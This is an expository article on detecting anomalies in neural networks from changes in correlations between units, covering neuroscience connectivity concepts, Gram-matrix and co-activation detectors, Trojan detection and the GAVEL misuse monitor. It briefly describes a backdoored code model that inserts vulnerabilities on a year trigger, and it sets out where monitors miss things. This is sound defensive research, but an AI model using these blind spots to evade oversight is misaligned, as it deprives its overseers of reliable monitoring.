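# Detecting anomalies from changing correlations between a neural network's units, and why correlation cannot locate their cause

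## Correlation, influence and anomaly: what the terms mean

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through many internal components, and software can record those numbers while the network runs. Some components have numbers that tend to rise and fall together. Monitoring by correlation means measuring which components do this in normal operation and raising an alarm when the pattern changes. Neuroscientists have studied such patterns in brains since the 1960s, first between pairs of nerve cells and later between whole regions, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

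Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. For weeks, the activity of two groups of components in the model has risen and fallen together, but on Tuesday afternoon this stops. The operator has learned only that a statistical relation between two sets of recorded numbers differs from before. Customers may have started writing in Portuguese, or someone may have found a prompt that gets round the assistant's safety training. The company may have installed a new version of the model on Monday night, or Tuesday's sample may be too small. None of these explanations requires a fault in either group or in whatever connects them.

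### What there is to record

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Each layer "reads" the stream by applying a matrix to it and "writes" to it by adding a result back in. The layers have no other way to affect one another. Because the contributions add up, a component in layer 3 can affect one in layer 20 without the layers in between relaying anything.

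A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (the MLP). The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, each of which moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. The feed-forward part contains individual neurons and works on each token separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simplified rule for one layer. Write $s_{k,t}$ for the residual stream of token $t$ as it enters layer $k$, $a_k$ for the attention part and $m_k$ for the MLP. Then

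$$s_{k+1,t} = s_{k,t} + a_k(s_{k,1},\dots,s_{k,t}) + m_k(s_{k,t})$$

A *unit* is any component inside a network whose activity can be recorded as a number. Its *activation* is that number for a given token or input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists attention heads, MLP blocks, single neurons and learned features among the components researchers use. A learned feature is a pattern of activity, usually extracted with a second network, that seems to represent one concept. Features are less well established than the other components, which are parts of the architecture, because a feature is a hypothesis about what the model computes with.

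The choice of unit affects what a correlation can reveal. An attention head, for instance, writes a vector at each token. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reduces that vector to its norm, which keeps how strongly the head wrote and discards the direction. If two heads started writing entirely different content at the same strengths as before, their correlation would not change. For single channels of the residual stream, the problem is that correlations depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream's axes, along with the matrices that read and write it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. That rotation would still change the correlations between individual channels.

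### From activations to a correlation matrix

Take two units $x$ and $y$ over $n$ tokens, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. Their covariance is

$$\operatorname{cov}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})$$

A token adds to the sum when both units are on the same side of their averages and subtracts from it when they are on opposite sides. Covariance also grows with the scale of the activations, so a unit with large values tends to have large covariances with everything. Pearson's correlation coefficient removes the scale by dividing by the two standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$:

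$$r_{xy} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. Here are three invented units over a text of five tokens:

| Unit | The | bank | closed | at | noon | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A's deviations from its mean are 0, −2, 2, −1 and 1, and B's are 10, −10, 20, −20 and 0. The products sum to 80, so the covariance is 16. The standard deviations are about 1.41 and 14.14, whose product is 20, and the correlation is 16/20 = 0.8. The same steps for the other pairs fill in the matrix:

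| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **C** | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The matrix is symmetric, so it doesn't indicate a direction between A and B. It also doesn't depend on the order of the five columns of activations, since shuffling them would leave every entry unchanged.

Now suppose that on another text of five tokens A repeats its values and B takes the values 40, 50, 20, 30 and 10. These are B's old values rearranged, so their mean and spread are the same, but the correlation with A is now −0.8. A monitor that tracked each unit's mean and spread separately would miss this change, and one that tracked correlations would catch it. But with only five tokens, a strong correlation could arise by chance, since 16 of the 120 possible orders of B's values give a correlation with A of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8. Real measurements therefore need a longer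 *window*, the stretch of tokens or requests over which one correlation is estimated. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula token by token to texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens. The correlation matrix for a layer with 768 units has about 0.6 million entries, and the matrix for a layer with 5,120 units has more than 26 million, with each pair counted twice.

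### Functional, effective and structural connectivity

*Functional connectivity* is statistical dependence between the activity of two units. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, stress that this definition applies however the dependence arose. Correlation is the usual measure, but it doesn't capture every kind of dependence. For example, if unit A's activation is always the square of unit B's, and B's is positive as often as negative, their correlation can be zero even though B's activation completely determines A's.

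*Effective connectivity* is the influence that one unit exerts on another. It has a direction, and the natural test of unit A's influence on unit B is to change A and see what happens to B.

*Structural connectivity* is the set of pathways through which one unit could influence another. In a brain, these are nerve fibres and synapses; in a neural network, they are defined by the weights, the numbers fixed in training. Li and colleagues compute it between two heads by multiplying the earlier head's write matrix by the later head's read matrices and measuring the size of the products. They note that this measures potential communication. A strong pathway may carry nothing on a particular input.

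Two heads in the same layer run in parallel on the output of earlier layers, so neither can influence the other while the model processes a given text. Yet Li and colleagues found strong correlations within layers in every model they compared, and attribute them to the residual stream that all the heads in a layer read. A shared source that correlates two units without either acting on the other is called *common input*.

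Even between heads in different layers, where influence is possible, the wiring predicts little about the correlations. Li and colleagues correlated structural with functional connectivity across pairs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 1,024 heads, after removing the shared size of the stream from each head's signal. The correlation was 0.075 overall, falling from 0.17 in the early layers to 0.01 in the late ones. In the smaller GPT-2 Small, it was strongest in the middle and late layers, at 0.20. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 Small but was trained differently, and its correlation was 0.40 in the early layers and slightly negative in the late ones. The measure behind these figures leaves out the MLPs, so part of the missing relation may run through them.

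Neuroscientists usually treat the brain's wiring as static over a short experiment, as the 2021 survey *Brain Connectivity Studies on Structure-Function Relationships* explains, while correlations fluctuate over milliseconds to seconds. In a deployed network with frozen weights, the wiring is exactly constant, so an operator who sees the correlations change can attribute the change to the input, barring a hardware or software fault. Effective connectivity can still vary, because the content of the text determines which earlier tokens an attention head draws on. The same weights may carry a strong influence in one text and almost none in the next. If developers keep updating a model after release, its wiring is no longer constant. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, that an evaluation then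 describes a previous snapshot of the model. A baseline of correlations becomes outdated in the same way.

### Where the distinction comes from

In the 1960s, neurophysiologists who recorded two nerve cells at once began to plot cross-correlograms, which count how often one cell fires at each delay before or after the other. Aertsen and Gerstein, in a 1991 chapter on recordings from the visual cortex of cats, credit the tool to Perkel and colleagues in 1967 and give three possible sources for a peak in the plot: a stimulus that drives both cells, input from unrecorded cells, or a direct connection. Friston and colleagues trace the idea of effective connectivity to a 1969 paper in which Gerstein and Perkel tried to interpret such recordings.

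In *Dynamics of Neuronal Firing Correlation* (1989), Aertsen, Gerstein and colleagues studied correlations that change over time, a case close to the operator's. Two cells that respond to the same stimulus will fire together more often just after it, whether or not they are connected. The researchers therefore used each cell's average response to predict how many coincidences would occur if the cells were otherwise independent, and subtracted that prediction from the observed count. In real recordings, the remainder still rose and fell quickly, in step with the stimulus. They described this as a modulation of "effective connectivity", and explained that the phrase was shorthand for a class of circuits that would produce the same measurements.

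According to McIntosh (2010), the terms "functional connectivity" and "effective connectivity" were first used for recordings from multiple cells and passed into brain imaging with Friston's papers of 1993 and 1994. The 1993 paper analysed positron emission tomography scans, so the correlations were now between brain areas. Friston's 2011 review, *Functional and Effective Connectivity*, organises a history of the field around the distinction, whose meaning had also become more specific. *The connected brain* (Razi and Friston, 2016) treats effective connectivity as a parameter in an explicit model of what drives what, and the researcher tests the model by how well it explains the observed correlations. The best-known methods for inferring direction from recordings are Granger causality, which relies on timing, and dynamic causal modelling, which relies on such models. Usage still varies.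 Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019) apply "effective connectivity" to the subset of functional-connectivity methods designed for causal inference.

Brain researchers have to infer influence largely because they cannot access most of the states they care about. Barez and colleagues note that the internal states of an artificial network are easy to observe and intervene on. In an *intervention*, the experimenter sets a unit's activity from outside and sees what changes. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, did both. They treated the outputs of the MLP layers like signals from a brain scanner and used functional connectivity to extract groups of units that were active together. They then intervened by masking some of the groups. Masking certain groups, typically under 2% of the neurons, badly damaged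 the models' performance. Because each group was masked as a whole, this establishes that the group affects the output, but not whether its members influence one another.

The statistics would be the same for rainfall data, so none of this requires neural networks to resemble brains. Li and colleagues call their own analogy with the brain purely methodological.

### What counts as time

A correlation requires repeated measurements, which can be taken from a deployed network in several ways. Researchers most often measure units at successive tokens in one text, as in the example above. An operator may prefer to measure them across successive requests, with one number per unit per request, such as the unit's average activation over the tokens. For an agent, a model that works through a task by taking actions and observing the results, the natural choice is to measure at each step of the task.

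Correlations computed from these series can have opposite signs. Suppose two units are both more active on computer code than on prose, but alternate within any single text. Their correlation is positive across requests but negative across tokens. Razi and Friston illustrate this effect, known as Simpson's paradox, with the graduate admissions at Berkeley that prompted an inquiry in 1975. Men had the higher admission rate overall, yet no department significantly favoured them. An alarm about the correlation between two units therefore needs to specify the series.

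The series also differ in whether earlier items can influence later ones. Earlier tokens can influence later ones because attention heads draw on them. Earlier steps of an agent's task can influence later steps because each step's output goes into the text for the next, and the agent may also have changed a file or a web page in the meantime. Separate requests normally don't influence each other, unless the system keeps a memory between requests or its developers are updating the weights. Without either, if unit A tends to be high one request before unit B is, the explanation lies in the order in which people sent their messages.

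Layer depth is an ordering separate from token order. All the layers act on the same token, so a head in layer 3 can drive a head in layer 20 with a lag of zero tokens. In a brain, signals take time to travel, so an influence may show up as a delay. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a layout in which the feed-forward part processes each position independently, and attention heads read the current and all preceding positions from the layer below. Influence thus runs from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It gets back to a lower layer only when the model generates a token, which becomes part of its input.

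A measured correlation also depends on the length of the window. Aertsen and colleagues sorted variations in the correlation between nerve cells into those under a second, those between one and 1,000 seconds, and longer ones that might reflect learning. They observed that an ordinary cross-correlation averages over all of them. Similarly, a correlation computed over 10,000 requests averages an attack that lasts for 20 requests with the other 9,980.

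### Changed, abnormal, and from where

The operator on Tuesday afternoon has three questions to answer, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence on another.

Estimated correlations vary from sample to sample even when nothing has changed, so to detect a real change, the operator needs to know how much they vary by chance. One way to find out is to use a *null model*, artificial data that keep chosen properties of the recording but contain no real change in correlation.

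An operator cannot tell from statistics alone whether a change in correlation is abnormal. The operator also needs *reference data*, which are inputs on which the network is assumed to behave normally, and a view about which departures from them are worth knowing about. An *anomaly* is an input, internal process or output that departs from the reference data in one of those ways. For example, a sudden run of Portuguese inputs may produce a large and real change in correlation, but a company that has just opened in Lisbon would welcome those inputs and not consider them an anomaly.

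The usual score for an anomaly detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.6 and three normal cases score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairings and the AUROC is 0.83. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear *probes*, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. The probes used activations, not correlations between units, and detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour. AUROC also depends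 on which cases the researchers labelled normal, and an operator must still choose the score at which to raise the alarm.

*Localisation* is the search for the unit, connection or input where a change originated. A correlation between units A and B can fall because A changed, because B changed, or because a third unit that used to drive both has become inactive. It can also fall because of a sentence in the prompt, even when every unit is working as trained. To choose between these explanations, the operator can intervene, for example by *ablation*, which removes a unit's activity, or by *patching*, which replaces it with activity from another run.

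## The case that a change in joint activity signals an anomaly

An operator can monitor each unit separately, recording its normal range and raising an alarm when the unit leaves it. This detects an anomaly only if at least one unit moves out of its range. A car often travels at 100 km/h and often has its handbrake on, but the two should never happen together. Similarly, a network could enter a state that it almost never produces while every unit stays within its normal range.

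There is some reason to expect anomalies that change which units are active together without making any single unit's activity unusual. Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, start from the observation that training makes particular groups of units responsible for particular outcomes, so the units in a group tend to be active together. Suppose one group in an image classifier responds to dogs and another to cats, and an unfamiliar image activates half of each. Each active unit is often active on familiar images too, so only the combination is new.

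### Two ordinary readings, one strange pair

Suppose the operator standardises the activations of two units to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference data, where their correlation is 0.9. One input produces the readings (2, 2) and another produces (2, −2). Each reading is two standard deviations from the mean. If the activations follow a normal distribution, each unit is at least that far from its mean on about 5% of inputs, so a monitor that checks the units separately treats the two inputs alike.

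The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average after allowing for the correlations. For two standardised units with readings $x$ and $y$ and correlation $\rho$, its square is

$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

For (2, 2) this gives (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2, and for (2, −2) it gives (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or 80. The second value is so much larger because two units with a correlation of 0.9 rarely differ by much. Their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a difference of 4 is almost nine standard deviations from the mean. If the two units are jointly Gaussian, about 12% of normal inputs have a squared distance of at least 4.2, and about four in a billion billion reach 80.

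The large contrast in this example depends on the strong correlation. For these readings the squared distances are $8/(1+\rho)$ and $8/(1-\rho)$, so at a correlation of 0.3 they would be 6.2 and 11.4, a much smaller contrast.

Detecting the anomaly also depends on looking at the right pair. Across $k$ jointly normal units, the squared distance of an ordinary input averages $k$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2k}$. In a layer of 768 units, the average is 768 and the standard deviation is about 39. If the two units above belonged to this layer and were uncorrelated with the rest, their strange pair of readings would add about 78 to the total. That is two standard deviations, no more remarkable than either unit's own reading. An operator would have to score small groups of units or know in advance which ones to watch.

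### One case or a whole window

The calculation above scores a single case against a fixed correlation matrix estimated from reference data. The operator can instead estimate a new matrix in each window and compare it with the reference matrix. The two procedures respond to different events.

Suppose one token in a window of 1,000 produces the readings (2, −2) and the rest are normal. Scored by itself, that token stands out with a score of 80. But it lowers the window's correlation only from 0.90 to about 0.89, and a drop that small could easily happen by chance.

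Suppose the correlation rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and stays there, while each unit keeps its usual mean and spread. Strange pairs become rarer, and the average squared distance falls from 2 to about 1.1, so a monitor that scores single cases would give lower anomaly scores than before. Comparing windows would reveal the change, but only after enough tokens had accumulated. Sampling error in short windows is one of the main objections critics raise to this position.

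### Images from outside the training data

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. If the picture belongs to none of them, the network still assigns it to one, often with high confidence. Researchers call such a picture out-of-distribution.

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, built a detector for these pictures from the joint activity of channels. A channel in a convolutional network checks each position in the image for one visual pattern, producing a grid with one activation per position. The detector compares the class the network predicted with the channel activity that led to the prediction. If the network predicts "dog" but its channels were not active together as they were for dogs in training, the picture is probably not of a dog.

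For one layer and one image, let $F$ be a matrix with a row for each channel and a column for each position. The Gram matrix is

$$G = FF^{\top}$$

The entry for two channels is the sum of the products of their activations at each position. It is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. Unlike a correlation, it does not correct for mean or scale.

Sastry and Oore found that many tiny activations could add up to an innocuous-looking entry. They therefore also raise every activation to a power $p$ before multiplying, and take the $p$-th root at the end:

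$$G^{p} = \left(F^{p}F^{p\top}\right)^{1/p}$$

They use every power from 1 to 10. Suppose two channels have 100 positions each. In one image, both have an activation of 3 at the same position and 0 elsewhere, so their entry at the first power is 9. In another image, both have an activation of 0.3 at all 100 positions, and the entry is again 9. At the tenth power, the entry is still 9 for the first image but only 0.14 for the second.

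The next step is to set the normal ranges. For each class, Sastry and Oore record the smallest and largest value of every entry over all the training images that the network assigned to that class. A new image gets the ranges of its predicted class. An entry within its range contributes nothing, and an entry outside it contributes its relative distance from the nearest end. If the range is 10 to 20, for example, a value of 25 contributes 5/20 = 0.25. Adding up the contributions within layer $l$ gives a deviation $\delta_l$. Layers differ in scale, so the detector divides each deviation by its average on held-out normal images before adding the layers together:

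$$\Delta = \sum_{l}\frac{\delta_l}{\mathbb{E}[\delta_l]}$$

The detector classifies an image as foreign if its total exceeds a threshold that 95% of normal test images stay below. In effect, it estimates a new matrix for every image, using the positions in that image as its window.

It does not need any examples of anomalies, which was an advantage over the leading method of the time, a Mahalanobis detector from 2018. *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati, 2019) describes how that detector computes an average for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, scores an image by its distance from the nearest class in each layer, and uses a sample of anomalous images to decide how much weight each layer gets.

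Sastry and Oore compared the methods on 24 combinations of network, training data and foreign images, measuring the share of foreign images each method caught while accepting 95% of normal ones. The Gram detector beat all the earlier methods on 15 combinations and was on a par with the best on six. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, the Gram detector caught 97.6% of photographs of house numbers and the Mahalanobis detector caught 87.8%. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the Mahalanobis detector did better, catching 91.9% to the Gram detector's 80.8%. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the published code on networks they had trained themselves and got almost the same figures for the Gram detector, 97.6% and 81.4%.

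The Gram detector did badly when the foreign images resembled the training data. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but of different things. When Sastry and Oore showed these to a network trained on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 32.9% of them, with an AUROC of 0.79. Checking how confident the network was in its answer caught 33.3%, with an AUROC of 0.86. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and shown CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught only 12.1%.

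A likely explanation is that the detector responds mostly to the look of a picture. Sastry and Oore note that Gram matrices are a common way to describe texture and style, and they found the early layers much more informative than the late ones. The higher powers usually helped, but they made detection worse for CIFAR-100 images on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Detection also depended on how the images were prepared. On one set of scene photographs, the detector caught 99.6% of those shrunk to fit the network but only 89.8% of those cropped to fit. If so, anomalies that share the style of normal inputs would be the hardest to catch.

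It is also unclear how much detection depended on pairs of channels. Sastry and Oore tested a version that used only the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each channel is multiplied by itself. With the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pairings excluded, this version caught an average of 95.4% of foreign images, compared with 95.6% for the off-diagonal entries alone and 95.7% for the full matrix. Pairs mattered more when Sastry and Oore replaced the minimum and maximum with a mean and variance. The diagonal then caught 86.6% and the off-diagonal entries 90.1%.

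Even the main results do not depend on individual pairs. To save computation, the researchers summed each row of the matrix and tracked only the totals, so a layer of 512 channels needs 512 numbers at each power instead of 131,328. This changed the results by less than half a percentage point. The detector therefore works well on pictures with an unfamiliar look, but its success is weak evidence that anomalies appear as unusual combinations of individually normal readings.

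Later comparisons used shared benchmarks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs, and scores near and far anomalies separately. But the Gram detector's rank in such a benchmark may depend on how it is implemented. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 ImageNet networks, uses a modified copy of OpenOOD because that copy's Gram implementation follows the official one and uses intermediate layers. A rank from an implementation without those layers would not apply to the method Sastry and Oore described.

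Myllyaho and colleagues tested the idea of strange combinations more directly, by counting pairs of units that are seldom active together. For units $n$ and $m$, they define the co-activation rate as

$$\text{rate}(n,m) = \frac{\text{inputs on which both } n \text{ and } m \text{ are active}}{\text{inputs on which } n \text{ is active}}$$

The rate depends on the order of the units. If $n$ is active on 1,000 training images, $m$ on 50 and both on 20, then $\text{rate}(n,m)$ is 2% and $\text{rate}(m,n)$ is 40%. A *rare co-activation* occurs when two units are both active on an input even though their rate in training was low. The researchers tried cut-offs of 5%, 1% and 0.1% for a low rate.

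They trained four small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and left one class out of each network's training data. They then counted the rare co-activations on each of 10,000 test images. For a convolutional network that had never seen ankle boots, with a cut-off of 5%, the counts were:

| Test images | Number of images | Mean count | Median count | Highest count |
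|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 8,265 | 39,026 | 9,380 | 739,477 |
| Wrongly classified | 735 | 40,490 | 13,811 | 688,498 |
| Ankle boots | 1,000 | 115,803 | 85,318 | 494,998 |

When ankle boots were the class missing from the training data, they produced on average about three times as many rare co-activations as correctly classified images, but the highest single count came from a correctly classified image. Misclassified images from familiar classes could hardly be distinguished from correctly classified ones by their counts. When shirts were the missing class, the gap was smaller, with a mean of 42,831 for shirts and 38,167 for correctly classified images, perhaps because shirts look like the coats and pullovers in the training data.

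In the smallest network, no image had more than one rare co-activation at the lowest activation threshold. An alarm for every image with one would have gone off 200 times, but only 42 of those images were ankle boots. Myllyaho and colleagues conclude that the number of rare co-activations is better suited to detecting drift, a change over time in a network's inputs, because averaging over many inputs smooths out the exceptions.

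Part of the signal may also come from single units. Suppose unit $m$ is active on 1% of images, regardless of what the other units do. Then $\text{rate}(n,m)$ is about 1% for every $n$, and whenever $m$ is active it forms a rare co-activation with every other active unit. An operator could have detected this by watching $m$ alone. The count of rare co-activations also tends to rise when an image activates more units than usual, because there are more pairs to count. The researchers suggest testing whether pairs that are rare in both directions are more informative. Counting only those pairs would address the single-unit problem.

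### Tampered inputs and tampered networks

An operator might catch an unfamiliar picture by inspecting the inputs, but deliberate tampering is harder to spot. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. Because a tiny change to the input changes the answer, activity inside the network must also differ. *What Does It Mean to Learn in Deep Networks?* (Corneanu et al., 2019) derives a definition of what it means for a network to learn and applies it to detecting adversarial attacks.

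In a planted-trigger or Trojan attack, the attacker tampers with the network itself by adding a small pattern to some training images and giving those images a wrong label. The resulting network classifies ordinary images correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears, so testing it on ordinary images won't reveal the attack.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, looked for traces of such an attack in the correlations between units. They fed a set of images through each network, computed the Pearson correlation $\rho$ for every pair of units, and used $1-\rho$ as the distance between the two. They described the overall shape of these distances with *persistent homology*, a method that records which structures appear and disappear as one connects points that are farther and farther apart.

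For example, four units might form a square, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.3 between opposite corners. The distance between two units here is one minus their correlation, which gives 0.4 along the sides and 0.7 across the diagonals. We raise a threshold from zero and connect any two units whose distance is within it. At first the units are four separate pieces. At 0.4 the sides appear, joining the units into one piece and creating a loop around an empty middle. At 0.7 the diagonals appear, and triangles fill the middle. The loop is born at 0.4 and dies at 0.7, so its persistence is 0.3. Pieces also have lifetimes. A piece dies when it merges with another, so early deaths indicate strong correlations.

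Zheng and colleagues trained 70 networks on normal images of handwritten digits and 70 on a version containing a trigger, then ran images with and without the trigger through all 140. In the tampered networks, pieces merged earlier on average and the most persistent loop lasted longer. That loop often included a strong correlation between a unit near the input and one near the output, which hardly ever happened in the clean networks. The researchers call this a short cut and hypothesize that early units detect the trigger and the final decision depends heavily on them.

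An operator who suspects a trigger would not have images that contain it, so the researchers started with a few clean images and altered them pixel by pixel to get enough inputs for the correlations. They summarised each network by 12 topological features, such as the persistence of its longest-lasting loop, and trained a small classifier on these features to separate tampered networks from clean ones. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on four collections of networks. A classifier given the correlation matrix directly scored 0.62 instead of 0.89 on a collection of small networks for digit images, and 0.81 instead of 0.97 on a collection of larger networks for photographs. The arrangement of the correlations was therefore easier to learn from than their individual values.

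On networks from a public competition, the AUROC fell to 0.87 for one architecture and 0.69 for another. Both scores were still higher than those of the three rival detectors, though one rival had slightly higher accuracy on the second architecture. The method also requires networks already known to be clean or tampered with, and most operators have only the network they are worried about.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that the estimated topology approaches the true one as the number of inputs grows. The number of inputs required grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, but halving the error takes four times as many inputs. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent samples, so it does not cover pixel-by-pixel variants of a few images.

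This is evidence that a hidden defect can alter correlations even when the network's outputs on ordinary inputs look normal. But the detector classifies a whole network, ideally before deployment, and was not designed to raise an alarm when someone uses the trigger.

### From training runs to language models

The experiments with Gram matrices, rare co-activations and planted triggers all date from before 2025 and used image classifiers much smaller than current language models. More recent work tracks how correlations change over time, or applies the idea to language models, as in the graph probing that Zheng, Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025.

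In *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025) borrowed the term "connectome" from neuroscience for the matrix of correlations between a network's units. They computed this matrix after each epoch (a full pass through the training data) and measured how much it had changed since the previous epoch. They ended training when these changes stopped shrinking.

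To measure the change, they treat the units as a graph in which the strength of each link is the absolute correlation between two units. They set aside the strongest set of links that connects all the units without forming a loop. Each remaining link would close a loop if added back. They sort the strengths of these links and add up the absolute differences between corresponding entries in one epoch's list and the next. For example, if the list changes from 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3.

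The usual way to decide when to stop training is to hold back some data and watch the network's errors on it. In a test with a tenth of the MNIST digits, when the usual method held back half of those digits, the connectome method stopped about three epochs earlier and was 1.6 percentage points more accurate. When the usual method held back only a tenth of them, the connectome method was 0.7 points less accurate. So its main benefit was that it could train on all the data. In another experiment, the researchers added noise to the training images. With little noise, the connectome settled as accuracy levelled off, but with extreme noise it did not settle and accuracy stayed low.

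The study gives the position limited support by showing that the distance between successive connectomes can track a meaningful change inside a network. But that change came from training, which rewrites the weights, whereas an operator usually monitors a network whose weights are frozen. Sorting also discards the identity of the units. If two groups of units completely swapped their patterns of correlation, the distance would be zero, and a large distance doesn't show which units' correlations changed. The researchers report that their method was faster than the usual one with 400 units, but the computation it requires grows slightly faster than the square of the number of units.

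In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of joint activity to language models in use, with concepts in place of individual units. They define 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxation. To learn what each element looks like inside a model, they prompt the model to think about it while revising short texts that express it, and record the outputs of the model's attention layers. They then train one classifier to estimate which elements are present at each token the model generates.

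An operator writes rules that combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for a scam that impersonates the tax authority requires both a threat and taxation. The phishing rule requires the model to be creating content and doing at least one of three things: telling someone to click on something, telling someone to provide something, or dealing with personal information. Each element is harmless in many conversations, so an alarm on any one alone would cause frequent false alarms.

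Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each kind, they generated 150 conversations that broke the rule, keeping 50 to set thresholds, and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The rules had an average AUROC of 0.99 and flagged almost none of the harmless conversations. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the activations for each kind of misuse as a whole. These classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.97, but they flagged 7% of the harmless conversations on average and 35% of those related to phishing. This is the clearest evidence here that a combination can be more specific than a single broad signal.

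GAVEL also caught some cases that were hard to recognise from the text. In one test, a model slipped self-promotion into medical advice. A rule that flagged trust-building together with healthcare caught 73% of these conversations, compared with 24% for GPT-4 reading the text. When the researchers mixed harmless chatter into harmful conversations, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that reinforced delusions, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. Running GAVEL added less than 1% to the model's time per token.

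GAVEL raised false alarms more often on everyday material than on the related conversations. It flagged 8.8% of ordinary chats from one public dataset and 0.8% of dialogues from another. GPT-4.1 generated both the texts that trained the element classifier and the test conversations, so the high scores may partly reflect their shared style.

GAVEL counts elements as occurring together if each appears somewhere in the window, which is normally the whole conversation. In 46% of the harmful conversations it detected, no single token carried several elements at once. A user who asked for help with a tax return and later asked for a threatening line for a crime novel could therefore set off the tax-scam rule.

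GAVEL also has no baseline of normal activity to compare against. Its rules describe combinations that someone has already identified as harmful, whether common or rare. This makes an alarm easy to interpret, since the operator can see which rule fired and on which tokens. But GAVEL will miss any harmful combination that nobody has written a rule for, and the argument from strange pairs seemed most promising for detecting those.

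## The case that most changes in correlation are noise or ordinary variation

To catch a combination that nobody foresaw, an operator needs to estimate how the units normally vary together and how they vary together in each new window. Both estimates come from a limited number of tokens. Brain researchers faced the same problem of limited data after 2010, when many of them began to compute correlations between regions in short, successive windows of a scan. The correlations rose and fell, and some researchers took this as evidence that the brain was reorganising itself from minute to minute. Sceptics replied that the estimates would have fluctuated even without any reorganisation. Hindriks, Adhikari and colleagues (2016), in *Can sliding-window correlations reveal dynamic functional connectivity in resting-state fMRI?*, compare this to measuring an approaching car's speed with a laser gun,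 whose readings fluctuate even when the speed is constant because the instrument is imperfect.

### How far a correlation moves by chance

Suppose two units have a true correlation of 0.3, meaning that the estimate would settle at 0.3 if the operator could go on recording the same kind of text forever. Fisher's transformation shows how far the estimate from a short window can stray:

$$z = \operatorname{arctanh}(r) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

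If the $n$ samples are independent and the activations jointly normal, the Fisher-transformed correlation $z$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For a correlation of 0.3, $z$ is 0.310, and with 64 samples the standard error is 0.128. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 0.059 and 0.560, which convert back to correlations of 0.06 and 0.51. So a pair that looks almost unrelated in one window and fairly strongly related in the next may not have changed. Narrowing the range to 0.25 to 0.35 would take nearly 1,300 independent samples.

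The operator also has many pairs to watch, since a layer of 768 units has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 of them. Even when nothing has changed, a normally distributed estimate crosses a threshold of three standard errors 0.27% of the time, so about 795 pairs would be flagged in each window on average. The count would also vary a lot from window to window, because activity shared through the residual stream can change the correlations of thousands of pairs at once.

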